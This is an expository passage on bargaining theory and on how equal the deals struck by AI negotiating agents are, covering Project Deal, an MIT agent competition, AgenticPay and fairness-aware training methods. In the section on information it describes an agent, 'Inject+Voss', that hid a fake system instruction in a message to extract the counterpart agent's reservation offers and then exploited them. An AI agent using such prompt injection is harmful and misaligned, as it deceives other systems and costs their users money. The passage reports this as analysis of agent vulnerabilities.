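The egalitarian deal does change. On the old scales, Ada's gain rises from 51.4 to 76 and Ben's falls from 51.4 to 38. Equal gains on the new scales correspond to a 2 to 1 ratio on the old ones, so whoever chooses the scales in effect chooses the division.

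The utilitarian deal changes as well, in the opposite direction. Pivato (2009), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that parties can easily manipulate this solution by rescaling the utilities they declare. If Ben doubles his declared utilities, his real gain rises from 20 to 50. Under the egalitarian solution he would do better to halve them, which would raise his real gain from 51.4 to 55.4 because he would seem to need more to keep up with Ada. This matters for any AI system that optimises one of these solutions using what the parties tell it.

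### Can we compare one person's gain with another's?

An equal-gains rule therefore needs some way to compare utility between people, as does the utilitarian rule, though for a different purpose. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) distinguishes comparisons used for efficiency, to find the largest total, from those used for equity, to decide how to share it.

Money is the most obvious common scale. When it can stand in for both bargainers' utility, Nash's solution gives them equal money profits. Money works badly as a scale for the workshop, because much of what Ada and Ben care about has no price.

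The economist John Harsanyi proposed making the comparison by imagining ourselves in Ada's position with Ada's tastes, then in Ben's position with Ben's tastes, and asking which change we would rather have. He thought people's psychology has enough in common for such judgements to be more than guesses. He also drew a utilitarian conclusion, which in this case rests on the fact that someone with an equal chance of being Ada or Ben would average 60 points under the utilitarian deal and 51.4 under the egalitarian one. The argument is strong if Ada and Ben will bargain many times and often swap roles. It is weaker if they bargain once, because the utilitarian deal leaves Ben with 20 points and the chance that he might have been Ada doesn't compensate him.

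Another option is to compare people by a fixed rule that sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. The outcome with the largest total gain on these scales is what Pivato calls the relative utilitarian solution. For Ada and Ben, it is the compromise, (60, 50), whichever units they started with. The rule treats everyone's range as equally important, which is both its appeal and its weakness. If the workshop is Ben's livelihood and Ada's hobby, his best outcome matters far more than hers, but both count as 1.

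In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls compares people not by utility but by their share of things that almost anyone needs, such as rights, opportunities and income. These are easier to observe than satisfaction. But two people with the same income may be able to do very different things with it, for instance if one is disabled.

Lionel Robbins raised the classic doubt about comparing utility between people. He argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle a dispute over which of two people gets more satisfaction from something. On this view, a comparison is a moral judgement, and economists shouldn't present it as a finding. A common reply is that people make such comparisons constantly. A parent with one free afternoon decides which child needs it more, and a stranger can see that a broken leg is worse than a stubbed toe. These examples show that people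 can make rough comparisons when the difference is large, but not that anyone could tell 51.4 from 47.5.

Using a solution that ignores scales may not avoid the problem. The textbook view is that these solutions involve no comparison between people, but the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions that view, and Shapley's work gives a reason to do so. Shapley accepts an outcome only if there are scales on which it is both efficient and equitable. The Nash deal passes this test. If each of Ben's points counts as 4/3 of one of Ada's, both gain 63.3, and no other deal has a higher total. The Nash solution therefore in effect treats Ben's points as worth a third more than Ada's. This exchange rate comes from the slope of the frontier, that is, from how easily the workshop's terms convert one person's gain into the other's, and not from any evidence about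 how much either of them benefits.

*Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) gives another reason why comparisons are hard to avoid. It shows that any solution that meets four conditions, one of which concerns bargains made in sequence, must equalise gains on *some* scales, though these may be stretched versions of the original ones. Anyone who wants consistent results from negotiations in stages therefore has to make some comparison, but the theorem doesn't identify the right one. Scale-free solutions are attractive when nobody has any information about what the deal means to each party, but it seems a mistake to adopt a rule that has to ignore such information when it is available, for example when one party is known to be choosing between the deal and eviction.

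### Is the disagreement point a fair place to start?

All of these gains are measured from the disagreement point. If that point is unfair, an equal division of the gains may be unfair too. Three of the four solutions depend on the disagreement point, while the utilitarian solution depends on it only through the requirement that both parties prefer the deal to no deal.

A neighbour's offer of $450 would strengthen the bicycle seller's position and raise the price that splits the surplus equally from $500 to $525. The seller could instead become stronger by threatening to scratch the buyer's car, at a cost to the buyer of $100, unless they make a deal. The buyer would then pay up to $700, and the equal split would be $550. By the usual arithmetic, each party would gain $150 and the utility gap would be zero, but $100 of the buyer's gain would come from avoiding the threatened damage.

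Nash's 1950 theory excludes the second case because it covers only situations in which neither person can affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent. Many real conflicts don't fit that description, and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite discussed one in a lecture published in 1955 as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. In his example, Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. They live in adjoining flats with thin walls and have only the same hour free each evening. Each would most like to play alone. If that is impossible, Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence.

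A breakdown of co-operation would therefore hurt Matthew less, which puts him in a stronger position. Braithwaite included this advantage in his calculation and concluded that Matthew should play on 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke on the other 17. His lecture was an early attempt to use mathematics to advise on fairness without judging whether jazz is better than Chopin.

Rawls objected to this result in *A Theory of Justice*, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because it makes people's shares depend on their power to intimidate. In his version of the example, Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing and Luke is a violinist who needs quiet, so by the same reasoning Matthew could play whenever he likes. Rawls thought bargaining theory lacks a morally acceptable starting point and cannot derive one from the preferences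 and powers that people happen to have. He proposed asking instead what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or tastes.

David Gauthier accepted much of the complaint but thought that bargaining theory could meet it. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) has two parts that bear on this. The first is a rule of division based on relative concession, which is the fraction of their possible gain that a person gives up:

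relative concession = (largest possible gain − actual gain) ÷ largest possible gain.

Gauthier's rule is to make the largest relative concession as small as possible, measuring each person's concession as a fraction of what they stood to gain. At the Nash deal, Ada concedes 36.7% and Ben 20.8%. At (70.4, 42.2) each concedes 29.6%, and any other deal would require one of them to concede more. With two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Gauthier argues that no rational person would make a larger relative concession than the other side has to. Since each fraction is calculated within one person's own range, the rule doesn't require comparing utility between people.

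The second part concerns the starting point. Gauthier holds that people should bargain from what they would have if nobody had improved their own position by making others worse off, an idea he borrowed from John Locke's account of property. This rules out the threat to scratch the car, so the fair price goes back to $500. The neighbour's offer still counts, because it leaves the buyer no worse off than if the seller didn't exist. Gauthier also argues that the stronger side should accept this starting point because a bargain made under coercion lasts only as long as the coercion does. In his fable, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily, but once the whips are gone, the freed slaves see no reason to serve.

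That answers Rawls well about threats but less well about luck. If a house buyer is desperate because of an illness, Gauthier's starting point leaves the desperation in place because the seller didn't cause it. Gauthier would say that the seller isn't responsible for it and owes no discount. For Rawls, the distribution of health, talent and inherited wealth is as arbitrary as the choice between trumpet and piano. The two also address different subjects, since Rawls's principles apply to a society's basic institutions and not to each sale of a bicycle. Someone could consistently think that taxes and public services should compensate for bad luck while individual bargains need only be free of threats.

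### What bargainers do when they know the stakes

The theories can also be compared with how people divide things. Early experimenters assumed that utility was the same as money, which made their experiments a poor test of theories in which people differ in how they value money. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this problem by having participants bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a cash prize, which could be different for the two players. If they failed to agree, neither won anything. Since each player could only win or not win, their utility on Nash's scale was just their chance of winning, however they valued money.

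In a game without further restrictions, the predicted split under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions is 50 tickets each, regardless of the size of the prizes. When players knew only their own prize, they settled close to 50–50. When both prizes were public and unequal, at $1.25 and $3.75, agreements shifted towards giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize. A 75–25 split would have equalised their expected winnings at about 94 cents each.

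In some of the games, one player could receive no more than 60 tickets. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would then be 62.5 to 37.5, while the Nash solution stays at 50–50. Players who didn't know each other's prizes still settled near 50–50, which supports Nash's independence condition as a description of behaviour, though not necessarily as a principle.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied what each player knew, with prizes of $20 and $5. The division depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both amounts. When that player did, agreements tended to move towards equal expected winnings; otherwise, they stayed near an equal split of the tickets.

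People evidently compare their gains with other people's when they can, and they use money to do it, even in a setting where two leading theories treat the prizes as irrelevant. They also seem selective about it. Equal tickets and equal winnings are both easy to defend as fair, and the player with the smaller prize tends to argue for equal winnings only after learning that the other prize is larger. An adviser or delegate that discovered the other side's stakes could therefore change which division its user thinks is fair, without changing the deals on offer.

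## How unequal are the deals that AI agents strike?

In bargaining theory, how people divide the gains depends on what they want and what they would have without a deal. When AI delegates do the bargaining, the division may also depend on which model each side uses, what instructions it has, whether it is buying or selling, and what it knows about the other side. These influences are hard to separate because delegates in a real market usually differ in several ways at once. Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, is the best attempt so far to isolate one of them using real people and their own belongings.

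### What is a stronger model worth?

Anthropic ran the market for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees of its San Francisco office, and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's delegate, which had $100 to spend. The delegates posted listings on the company's Slack, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals without consulting their users.

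The study ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was binding. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to hand over the goods. They didn't know which market was real or how the four differed until the study ended. The same people took part in every market with the same goods and instructions, and chance decided who had which model in the mixed ones, so the model is the most likely explanation for any difference in how well people did.

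For the same item, a seller's delegate running on Opus got $2.68 more than one running on Haiku, and a buyer's delegate running on Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price, or an eighth of the $20.05 mean.

A change in price shifts the utility gap by twice as much, because each extra dollar adds to the seller's gain and reduces the buyer's by the same amount. On Anthropic's estimates, if a seller with Opus and a buyer with Haiku swapped models, the price would fall by $5.13 and the gap would shift by $10.26 in the buyer's favour. But if both upgraded from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Each person therefore has a reason to pay for the better model, although the price advantages would almost cancel out if everyone did.

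Some individual differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked $40 for it and let a buyer talk it down to $35. These examples are not typical. The $27 difference on the bicycle is more than seven times the average difference of $3.64 across the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other.

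Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. This $5.55 difference probably exaggerates the effect of the buyer's model, because the two groups of sales may include different goods. When Anthropic compares sales of the same item, a buyer with Haiku pays $2.45 more than a buyer with Opus.

Participants also made about two more deals each when they had Opus. That is a large difference, since each deal involves two people and 186 deals among 69 people is therefore 5.4 per person. Someone who misses a deal gains nothing from it, so Haiku's users may have lost more from missed deals than from bad prices, though we can't tell without knowing what each deal was worth to them. We also don't know whether Opus created these extra deals or took them from other delegates. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average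 of 196, so the binding all-Opus market, with 186, wasn't unusually busy. This is consistent with Opus delegates winning deals that Haiku delegates would otherwise have made, but a single market is weak evidence.

Even the price effects may not come entirely from haggling, because models were assigned to users at random but the pairings that led to deals were not. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its advantage came from choosing whom to bargain with. The user benefits either way, but a rule about how delegates haggle would not reduce the part of the gap that comes from how they find each other.

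The sample is narrow too. All the participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the models, and they were trading cheap goods with colleagues. One told Claude it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Anthropic calls the project a pilot and says it did not make the market especially competitive. A business that negotiates with thousands of strangers would have more reason to use an advantage, so the effect could be larger elsewhere. It could be smaller for goods with a well-known price, since there is less to haggle over.

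Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and the near-identical fairness ratings for the two models' deals support this. But among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the set of deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily come from chance, but we might also see it if a modest majority could tell the difference. Participants also rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference also too small to distinguish from chance.

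Other research is divided on how much the model matters. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article about an earlier study of AI agents in consumer markets, describes the agents' negotiating skills as wildly different. But *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four language models with human negotiators, finds that more capable models don't negotiate better. Project Deal is stronger evidence on what happens when a strong model negotiates with a weak one, because it put both in the same market and assigned them at random.

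### Do instructions matter?

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent and others for an aggressive one. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive tactics, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but in their interviews they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. When Anthropic accounts for those asking prices, the advantage shrinks to about $1, which is not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were also not significantly more likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could also be due to chance.

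Anthropic doubts that the delegates were ignoring their instructions. One user asked for a delegate that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act throughout. A better objection is that participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may own different things or want them less. With only 69 participants, a modest effect would also be easy to miss.

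Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, addresses self-selection. After the employees' agents had traded, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, varying the models and instructions itself. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. Instructions may still have an effect, and the ranking depends on how much the researchers varied each factor. A larger difference between the models, or a smaller one between the instructions, would make the model look more important.

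Instructions mattered much more in the competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran in February 2025, in which warm agents received better ratings from their counterparts. As Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, participants wrote a prompt for an AI agent, refined it by practising on the sale of a used lamp, and then entered the agent in a tournament with three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition drew entrants from more than 40 countries and involved over 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on the same model, so a better model cannot explain why some agents won.

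Warm agents generally got better results, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was prompted to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value for itself. Walsh adds that aggressive agents could sometimes get strong terms when they reached a deal.

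Both can be true, because an agent gets nothing when talks fail, however good its terms are when it does get a deal. Failed talks can also make an aggressive agent look fairer than it is. Each failure has a utility gap of zero, so including failures with the lopsided deals lowers the average gap, even though the other side would have been better off with almost any agreement.

A warm agent can still strike an unfair deal. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" was prompted to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" from the deal. According to MIT Sloan, it was good at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving its counterpart with a good impression. If it had sold the bicycle for $590, the buyer might still have been delighted with the price.

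The competition can't show that warmth caused the better results, because entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who thought to make their agents friendly may also have given better advice about when to concede. A cleaner test would add or remove warmth from otherwise identical prompts. Aggression has worked in other settings. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents in the same multiplayer bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected them. The language models bargained more conservatively and gained about as much as people did. Aggression may work better when a rejected offer means losing only a turn than when it ends the negotiation.

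Prompts mattered in the competition but made no detectable difference in Project Deal, perhaps partly because the competitors were trying to win and had time to refine whole strategies, while Anthropic's employees mostly passed on a preference about tone in a short interview. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affect how well their agents perform. If that holds more widely, giving everyone the same model would not be enough to make their deals equal, because some people would still write better instructions.

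### Lopsided deals between identical models

Project Deal measures how much the choice of model changes a price, but not how unequal the deals were to begin with. If every seller in the all-Opus markets had taken 80% of the surplus, the difference between Opus and Haiku could still have been $2.68. AgenticPay, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, gives a better idea of overall inequality because each side's gain is known and the same model plays both sides.

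The five models tested on the benchmark's 160 tasks nearly always reached a deal. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations timed out, depending on the model. But the deals left 33% to 43% of the possible joint gain unclaimed on average. In the bicycle sale with delivery, the parties could gain at most $225 together, so losing a third of that would cost them $75 in total.

Finding an efficient deal and splitting the gains evenly were separate problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both this efficient and balanced enough to count as fair. GPT-5.4 came close to the frontier in only 14.5% of its agreements, yet 8.1% met both tests. So about 60% of Claude's efficient deals failed the fairness test, compared with about 44% of GPT-5.4's. In each of these failures, the worse-off side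 got less than roughly 30% of the available surplus. No model met both tests in more than 8.9% of its agreements. A more capable model could therefore strike more efficient deals without making them fairer.

When copies of one model negotiate with each other, neither side has the better model, but AgenticPay still scores the buyer and seller separately. The bonuses and the discount for slow deals are the same for both, so a difference between their average scores shows which side gained more. Dividing that difference by the 80 points available for gains, and adjusting for the discount, gives the approximate gap as a share of the largest possible joint gain.

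| Model on both sides | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Average advantage, as a share of the maximum joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.6 | 37.8 | Buyer, about 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 32.8 | Buyer, about 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.7 | 34.6 | Seller, about 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 23.1 | 30.8 | Seller, about 10% |
| InternVL3-38B | 21.8 | 23.3 | Seller, about 2% |

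Neither buyers nor sellers have a consistent advantage. Buyers did better when both sides used Gemini, and sellers did better when both used Qwen, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Every model had the same tasks, so differences in how the models bargain must explain some of this result, although Liu and colleagues' main results come from one run of each task. A marketplace could therefore give buyers and sellers the same agent and still favour one group. Gaps in individual deals may also be larger than the averages show.

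*PieArena*, a 2026 benchmark based on exercises from business school negotiation courses, separates these influences by having each model negotiate against itself, other models and people. A gap between two copies of one model can only come from the role, the scenario or chance, so comparing it with the gap between different models helps show how much the model contributes. The benchmark's ranking method also corrects for advantages built into the exercises. Without that correction, a model that played the easier role more often would look like a better negotiator than it is.

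*PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* also reports that its agents outperform trained business students. If so, a person who negotiates with a company's AI delegate without AI help may be at a greater disadvantage than someone who sends even a relatively weak AI delegate of their own.

### What each side knows and where it starts

In Project Deal, Opus and Haiku worked from the same interviews, so the price difference between them did not come from one knowing more about its user. But information can have a large effect on the division, as one of the most successful agents in the MIT competition showed. "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which means hiding a command in an ordinary message to try to make another AI system obey it. According to MIT Sloan, the agent sent what looked like a system instruction asking for three offers, from the counterpart's opening position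 to its best and final one, with a promise that the sender would not see the answers. The agent then used the answers in the negotiation and did especially well at claiming value.

In the bicycle sale, a seller's delegate that fell for this might reveal that it would accept $400. The buyer's delegate could then offer $405 and refuse to go higher, which would give the buyer $195 of the $200 surplus. Walsh points out that a human seller would probably recognise the request as inappropriate. A person who uses a badly protected delegate could therefore do worse than one who negotiates alone.

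Liu and colleagues ran a small test of a different trick, in which a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition to the contract, such as the right to a refund for the next hundred years. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL consistently refused. This is reassuring, but the test also shows a weakness in measuring the gap by price alone, since a seller who accepted such a clause would appear to have won.

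Estimating the other side's limit can also help. AgenticPay's agents write a private estimate of their opponent's reservation value before each message. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from Qwen3-VL, its overall score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in negotiations with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. The score combines the size of the joint gain, its division and the speed of the deal, so the drop doesn't show whether the estimates made the deals more equal. The test also removed the step for both sides, so it doesn't show what happens when only one side makes estimates.

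The parties' starting positions are harder to study, because a worse fallback can justify a worse price under several theories of fairness. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers of the MIT competition, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because someone with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful. The success of warm agents in the competition may therefore be weak evidence about bargaining that involves a tenant who has nowhere else to live.

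*LLM Rationalis?* tests unequal power directly in six scenarios. It finds that people adapt to the situation, while language models fix on points near the extremes of the range of possible deals, whatever their leverage. This could help or hurt someone in a weak position. In Muthoo's house sale, where the buyer alone could expect to pay £69,000, a delegate that ignored the buyer's desperation might hold out for £52,000 and get it, but it might also lose the house.

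Competition changes the parties' positions too. In AgenticPay, the average overall score fell from 36.4 in negotiations between one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in markets with more participants. Liu and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure of strategic reasoning, and some of it probably is, because agents in these markets also have to find the right partner. But the score is highest when two parties split the surplus equally, and we wouldn't expect an equal split when three buyers want the same flat. A seller who bargains competently by using the buyers' competing offers to raise the price will therefore lower the score.

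### Which results are out of date?

Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since surpassed. The model in the MIT competition dates from early 2025 or before, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from late 2025, and the leading models in AgenticPay from early 2026. The specific failures are the findings most likely to have changed. Newer models may claim more of the joint gain than the 57% to 67% that Liu and colleagues measured, and developers have had a strong incentive to make them resist prompt injection. *LLM Rationalis?* concludes that better models don't negotiate better, but it tested only four models.

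The advantage of having a better model than the other side's is likely to last longer, because it depends on the difference between the two models and not on how good either one is. But its size could change a great deal. The $2.68 and $2.45 figures come from one pair of models from one company, and the difference between a free model and an expensive one could now be larger or smaller. Project Swap suggests that the choice of model still mattered in September 2026, but its participants traded books, so it doesn't give a newer dollar figure.

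More recently, Yale researchers compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relays the university's description of the results as "some of the clearest answers yet" on which AI system comes out ahead and why. The announcement doesn't name the models or the winner, so it gives no basis for updating Project Deal's estimate of what a better model is worth.

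## How can a fairness aim be built into a system?

Two copies of the same model can strike a lopsided deal, so giving both sides equally good agents doesn't guarantee equal gains. A builder who wants more equal deals can give the system a fairness-aware objective, one that covers how the gains are divided as well as how large they are. Some researchers train a bargaining agent with this objective, while others use it to adjust a recommended outcome as the system produces it. Some forecasting systems are also trained with a "fairness" term, but they don't change how the gains are divided.

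### Rewarding equal gains

The reward used in training can greatly affect how evenly an agent divides things. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) compares two older agents that negotiated over books, hats and balls in the Deal or No Deal dataset. The difference between the two sides' utilities was about 0.9% of their total for the agent trained only to imitate people, and about 25.7% for the agent trained further to maximise its own score.

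Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, rewarded equality instead. Their system, FDHC, plays the seller in a business-school exercise about a used car. The seller can't accept less than $12,500 and the buyer can't pay more than $13,500, so the surplus is $1,000 and a price of $13,000 splits it equally.

FDHC is given only its own limit, so it estimates the surplus, first from the description of the car and later from the offers. It then calculates the egalitarian solution for that estimate. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, generates five plausible offers, and a search procedure looks ahead through possible replies to each. A second neural network scores the positions the search reaches. FDHC makes the offer with the best score, and GPT-3.5 puts it into words.

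The scoring network learns from practice games. If the seller gets at least as much as in an equal split, the reward is the smaller of the two gains. If the seller gets less, the reward is the negative of that number. In the bicycle sale, a price of $500 would give a reward of 100, the highest possible. A price of $560 would give 40, and $440 would give −40. The reward favours equality first and the system's own side second. Oddly, $499 would give −99, while $401, a far worse price for the seller, would give only −1. Aiming slightly high reduces the risk of a large penalty, and in tests FDHC's average price was a little above the midpoint.

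In 100 simulated negotiations with a GPT-4 buyer, FDHC's utility gap averaged 12% of the surplus, compared with 53% to 88% for six other automated sellers. More than half of its deals had no gap. A version without the search averaged 36%, so both the target and the search seem to have helped. Average prices can mislead because high and low prices cancel out. GPT-4's average price as a seller was $12,968, closer to the midpoint than FDHC's $13,062, but its average gap was 57%.

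Shea and Yu then had 30 people bargain with both FDHC and GPT-4. The average gap was 61% of the surplus with GPT-4 and 30% with FDHC, and people rated the two about equally good and equally human-like. The human buyers paid an average of $12,702 with GPT-4 and $13,032 with FDHC, because the fairness target had made the system a tougher seller. A fairness aim can therefore protect a delegate's user if the delegate would otherwise concede too much.

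These results cover only negotiations that went fairly smoothly, because Shea and Yu removed conversations in which their price-handling software failed or a person walked away from a profitable deal. The models are also long out of date, and a current one might bargain quite differently without special training. The method is less dated, since a builder could replace GPT-3.5 with a newer model.

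A more lasting problem is that opponents can exploit the system, as Shea and Yu acknowledge. Suppose FDHC has come down to $13,000 while the buyer is still offering $12,000. Its next estimate of the surplus runs from its own limit of $12,500 up to $13,000, so its equal-split target drops to $12,750. A buyer can therefore lower the target by refusing to raise the offer. On its final turn, FDHC offers to sell for $100 above its limit to avoid ending without a deal. A buyer who knew this could wait and get the car for $12,600, taking $900 of the $1,000 surplus.

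Shea and Yu prove that the expected outcome is an equal split if both sides' estimates of the surplus are right on average and the outcome the opponent aims for meets symmetry, a mild form of efficiency and strong monotonicity. But Kalai's argument for the egalitarian solution shows that these last three conditions lead to equal gains. The proof in effect assumes an opponent who already wants an equal split and so least needs correcting.

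Agents can also equalize the wrong thing. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiated over shared resources that they needed for different projects. Both agents asked for identical quantities in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The paper calls these equal splits "perfunctory fairness", a shortcut that lets the agents avoid finding out what each needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7%.

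We can't conclude from these figures that equal splits caused the waste, since unequal rounds may have gone wrong just as often. But Nash's barter example illustrates the danger. Giving Bill and Jack the same number of objects would ignore that the pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. A fairness-aware objective has to be based on gains, so the system needs information about what things are worth to each party.

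### Steering a recommendation

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) applies the fairness target while the system is generating its output. The system is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and removes the noise in small steps until the result resembles its training data. Here the result is a pair of utilities, one for each party. Much of the training data comes from human negotiations, so without correction the model tends to reproduce the kind of deals people made, including poor ones.

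In the last part of the process, a formula scores each draft, and the system shifts the draft in whichever direction lowers the penalty. Leaving out some smoothing, the formula is

penalty = −*α* × [log(gain₁) + log(gain₂)] + *β* × [shortfall₁ + shortfall₂] + *γ* × overshoot.

The two logarithms sum to the logarithm of the product of the gains, so the first term pulls the draft towards the Nash solution. A shortfall is how far a party's utility falls below what it would have without a deal, so the second term penalises deals worse than that party's reservation value. The overshoot is how far the draft lies beyond an assumed limit on what the parties can achieve together. The numbers *α*, *β* and *γ* weight the terms. If a draft gave the bicycle's seller the equivalent of a $380 price, the second term would push it back above $400, and the first would then move it towards $500.

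Singh and colleagues tested the model on invented negotiations, on Deal or No Deal, and on CaSiNo, a dataset in which campers divide food, water and firewood. "Nash efficiency" is the average product of the parties' gains, as a percentage of the product at the Nash solution.

| Dataset | Deals acceptable to both parties, without and with guidance | Nash efficiency, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
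| Synthetic | 93.9% and 100% | 24.29% and 99.45% |
| Deal or No Deal | 100% and 100% | 67.47% and 88.67% |
| CaSiNo | 100% and 100% | 5.64% and 54.24% |

Guidance could not improve acceptability on the two human datasets, because the unguided model already had a perfect record on both. Guidance did make a large difference to Nash efficiency, and its timing mattered. On the synthetic data, a single correction at the end reached 50.55%, guidance at every step reached 59.29%, and guidance in only the last part of the process reached 99.45%. Early drafts are mostly noise, so correcting them can do more harm than good.

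The efficiency scores for the human datasets call for more caution. The guided model's average products were 0.4434 and 0.2712, which are 88.67% and 54.24% of 0.5. If neither party has anything without a deal and the Pareto frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1, the shape the guidance formula assumes, 0.5 is the largest possible product. The scores therefore appear to measure closeness to one idealised outcome, about 0.71 for each party, whatever the people in the dataset were dividing, rather than the share of what those particular negotiators could have achieved. Singh and colleagues also chose the guidance settings by comparing many combinations on the test data, which tends to inflate the results.

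Even perfect guidance of this kind might not produce equal gains, because the formula doesn't penalise the gap. For Ada and Ben, it would lead to the Nash solution and leave Ada 15.8 points ahead. The method also requires both parties' disagreement points and priorities, which Singh and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation is serious because each side in most bargains has reason to hide that information.

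### From a pair of utilities to a deal

A system that recommends a utility for each party, such as 0.71, must turn those numbers into an allocation of items before the parties can sign a contract. In *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, which appeared three months later, Singh adds a step that compares the recommended utilities with those of every possible allocation and picks the closest. The system can therefore always return an allocation, even when none is acceptable to both parties and the Nash solution is undefined.

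This may not be an advantage. If the buyer were willing to pay at most $380 for the bicycle, any price would leave at least one party worse off than no deal, so the system should recommend that they not trade. Singh acknowledges that the extra step can't create an acceptable allocation where none exists.

The later system also penalises inequality directly. Its penalty is

shortfalls below reservation utilities + shortfalls below "security levels" + 0.5 × |*u*₁ − *u*₂|,

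where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two parties' utilities. A party's security level is the combined value of the half of the items it likes most, rounded up, so with three items it is the value of the best two. Compared with the Nash solution, the reported gap fell from 28.3% of the total utility to 2.1% on CaSiNo, from 13.6% to 0.6% on Deal or No Deal, and from 18.2% to 9.9% on synthetic data. The total utility was only 1% to 3% lower. That would be a cheap way to make deals much more equal.

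The totals come from the final allocations, but the gaps come from the recommended utilities, which the system calculates before it looks for an allocation that delivers them. On CaSiNo, no allocation could do so. Singh treats food, water and firewood as three indivisible items. In the dataset's usual scoring, which fits Singh's published totals, a camper's first, second and third priorities are worth 5, 4 and 3 points. One camper gets at most one item, worth at most 5 points, and the other gets at least two, worth at least 7. The gap is therefore at least 2/12, or 16.7%, of the total.

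That is about eight times the reported 2.1% and above Singh's 15% limit for an equitable deal. The security levels have a similar problem, because two people can't both get the value of their two favourite items when there are only three to share. The real campers had three packages of each item and could divide them more evenly, so some of the inequality comes from how Singh simplified the task. A fairer test would measure the gap in the final allocation. Until someone does that, we know that the system's final allocations involve a loss of 1% to 3%, but not how much they reduce inequality.

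### Predicting a gap without narrowing it

The forecasting model that Singh trained on records of negotiations, called ST-GFN, uses similar mathematics to predict outcomes instead of changing them. Its training minimises

total loss = outcome loss + utility loss + *λ* × (predicted gap − actual gap)².

The first two terms penalise wrong predictions about whether the parties will reach a deal and how much each will gain. The third is the "fairness" term, which Singh gives a weight *λ* of 0.7. Both gaps are absolute differences between the parties' utilities, so a forecast of equal gains from the $560 bicycle sale gets a fairness penalty of 120², or 14,400.

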